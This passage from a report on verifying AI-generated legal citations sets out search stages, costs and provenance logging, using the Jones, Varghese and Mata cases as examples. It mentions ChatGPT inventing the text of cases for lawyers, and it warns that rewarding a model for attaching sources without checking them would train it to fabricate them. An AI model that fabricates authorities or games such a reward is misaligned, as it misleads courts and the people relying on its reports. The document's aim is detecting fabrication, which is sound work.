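The search starts with the citation number. *Jones* has no volume and page, so it can't be looked up this way. If a citation does have them, the verifier should also check which case is on that page. An archive may lack a decision, but if another opinion is on the cited page, as in *Varghese*, the citation must be wrong. The error could still be a typo, so the search should continue.

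The verifier next searches for the party names, "Jones" and "Gelb", in First Circuit decisions from March 2017, spelling out abbreviations and trying likely misspellings. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk, for example, ruled out both "Varghese" and "Vargese". A matching name alone is not enough. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision from 1996, but the Eleventh Circuit decision of the same name that Mata's lawyers cited does not exist.

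A case name can also appear in documents that only repeat the citation. The only source on Westlaw that cited the Sixth Circuit's supposed *Berg* decision was the party's own brief. Court opinions can contain fabricated citations too, because judges quote them. One Tennessee decision in Charlotin's tracker opens with an editor's note that it preserves nonexistent citations. GPT-5 verified *Walters v. Benedict College* partly through another court document, so it mattered that the document relied on the case and did not mention it as a fake.

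The docket number is the best clue for *Jones*. Looking up 15-1680 on PACER leads to the case, and the docket sheet shows a judgment on March 23, 2017. The verifier can then confirm that the decision exists, but not what it says. It has to open the docket because a convincing number doesn't prove that a case exists. Cronkite News (2025) reports that three fake citations in an Arizona disability appeal included case numbers and the initials of real judges.

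This stage is not yet possible through an open archive for many state rulings. Hicks writes that Free Law Project plans to add dockets and filings from courts in five states to CourtListener soon.

Before paying for the text, the verifier checks the court's website. The First Circuit posts its opinions there but not its judgments, so *Jones* is missing. The verifier then buys the judgment from PACER, probably for less than a dollar. Trying Westlaw first would have cost more and found nothing. But if a citation has only a Westlaw number, it makes sense to start with Westlaw, which can look the number up directly.

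If the text still can't be found, a person can ask the clerk's office. This may be the only option for a paper file, a state trial ruling or a federal document that the filing system has locked. The clerk can also confirm that a case does not exist, which failed searches cannot do.

The delays in this table are rough estimates:

| Stage | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Citation number | Free on CourtListener | Seconds |
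| Party names | Free on CourtListener; PACER charges by the page, even for no results | Seconds to minutes |
| Docket number | Up to $3 for the docket sheet | Minutes |
| Court website | Free | Minutes, with different software for each site |
| Paid copy | Up to $3 on PACER; up to $100 for a search in a commercial database | Minutes |
| Human check | Staff time, plus any fee the clerk charges | Minutes for a simple check; days or weeks for a paper file |

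Comparing the judgment with the claim is cheap once the verifier has the text. The models in Demir's test cost less than 70 cents per 1,000 questions, though they read short excerpts, not whole decisions. In this example, the verifier should report that *Jones* exists and supports the claim, but only as persuasive authority. If it had read only the docket sheet, it should have confirmed that the case exists and answered "cannot tell" about the pepper spray.

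### Making the model attach its source

A developer could avoid much of this search by requiring a language model to attach the text of any authority that a free search cannot find. This would apply the idea behind Rule 32.1(b) to language models.

The text must come from a search tool rather than from what the model learned in training. A model trained on *Jones* has no copy to attach, and if the developer requires one, the model may make up the text, as ChatGPT did for Mata's lawyers. Rewarding a model for attaching texts without checking where they came from would train it to fabricate them.

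The software around the model should therefore save each file as the search tool downloads it, with its web address and the time. It can also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This adds almost no cost or delay. A matching hash shows that the model has not edited the document since the download, but it does not show that the document came from a court.

To authenticate a copy that someone else supplies, the verifier needs evidence outside that person's control. For a federal decision, it can open the docket and check that the judge, filing date and page count match. Downloading a second copy from the court and comparing the two is better, and costs at most another $3 for a ruling on PACER. A certified copy from the clerk is stronger evidence still, but is worth waiting for only if the decision could change the result.

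A free test is to look up the citations inside the attached decision. Castel listed six in *Varghese* that did not exist as given. Their volume and page numbers all led to other cases, so a lookup that also compared case names would probably have flagged all six. But passing the test is weak evidence that a decision is genuine, because a newer model could write a fake decision full of real citations.

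The main objection to requiring copies is that it is hardest on people with the least access. A tenant may learn about a helpful ruling from a news article and have no way to get the text. The Manhattan rule avoids this by requiring copies only from lawyers. A verifier could similarly require them from AI systems and law firms, but search for the text itself when a person has no lawyer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically at or before filing. If the screening tool could not find a cited decision, it could prompt the filer to upload a copy before a judge saw the brief. That might take a day or two, whereas Mata's lawyers took two weeks to file their copies. It would work only if the prompt were worded as a request for the source, with no accusation that anyone had invented it.

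### Saying where the verifier looked

A verifier that still cannot find an authority should list the collections it searched. Lawyers already do this when they challenge a citation. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), the defendants' lawyer declared that she had searched Westlaw, LexisNexis and Google for two apparently non-existent cases. Both citations were to the *Federal Reporter*, so her failure to find them was strong evidence that the cases did not exist. The same searches would have been much weaker evidence against an unpublished order like *Jones*.

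The list should include the date of each search, because collections change. Westlaw added *Bey v. Schwartz*, the Seventh Circuit's ruling on an Illinois prisoner's sentence, about eight years after the decision. The verifier should also record the exact search terms and note whether each search found nothing or was blocked by the website.

For *Jones*, a verifier that had opened the docket sheet but not bought the judgment might report: "No text found on CourtListener or the First Circuit's website on November 24, 2026. PACER lists a judgment on the cited date. Westlaw not searched." A reader would know that the case is real and that the next step is to buy the judgment. The software already has this information, so reporting it takes almost no extra work. The report also lets a researcher rerun old searches and correct the verdicts when a database grows.

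### What neutral citations would fix

Neutral citations, the numbers that courts assign to their own decisions, would give a public identifier to many decisions that lack one. If *Walters* had carried one, the verifier would not have needed Westlaw's private number to identify it. Courts that use neutral citations often number the paragraphs too, so a verifier could check a pincite without the publisher's page breaks.

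They could also help researchers count missing decisions. If a court numbers its decisions from 1 each year without skipping any, an archive that holds 1 to 40 and 42 to 100 is missing number 41. McAlister had to compare totals because she had no such list. A citation to number 900 from a court that issued only 600 decisions that year would be false. This works only if the court also numbers its unpublished decisions and publishes the highest number it assigned.

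Assigning a number when the court files a decision should cost very little once the filing software supports it. But the benefit would come slowly unless courts also numbered their older decisions.

A neutral citation does not supply the text, so it cannot close a document gap, and it is easy to imitate. One of the fake cases in *Mata* was *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, 2013 IL App (1st) 111279-U. The citation follows Illinois's own format, in which "U" marks an unpublished order, and Mata's lawyers told the judge that the opinion was unpublished. A verifier that checked only the format would have accepted it. To detect the fake, the verifier would need the Illinois court's records or a list of the numbers the court had issued.
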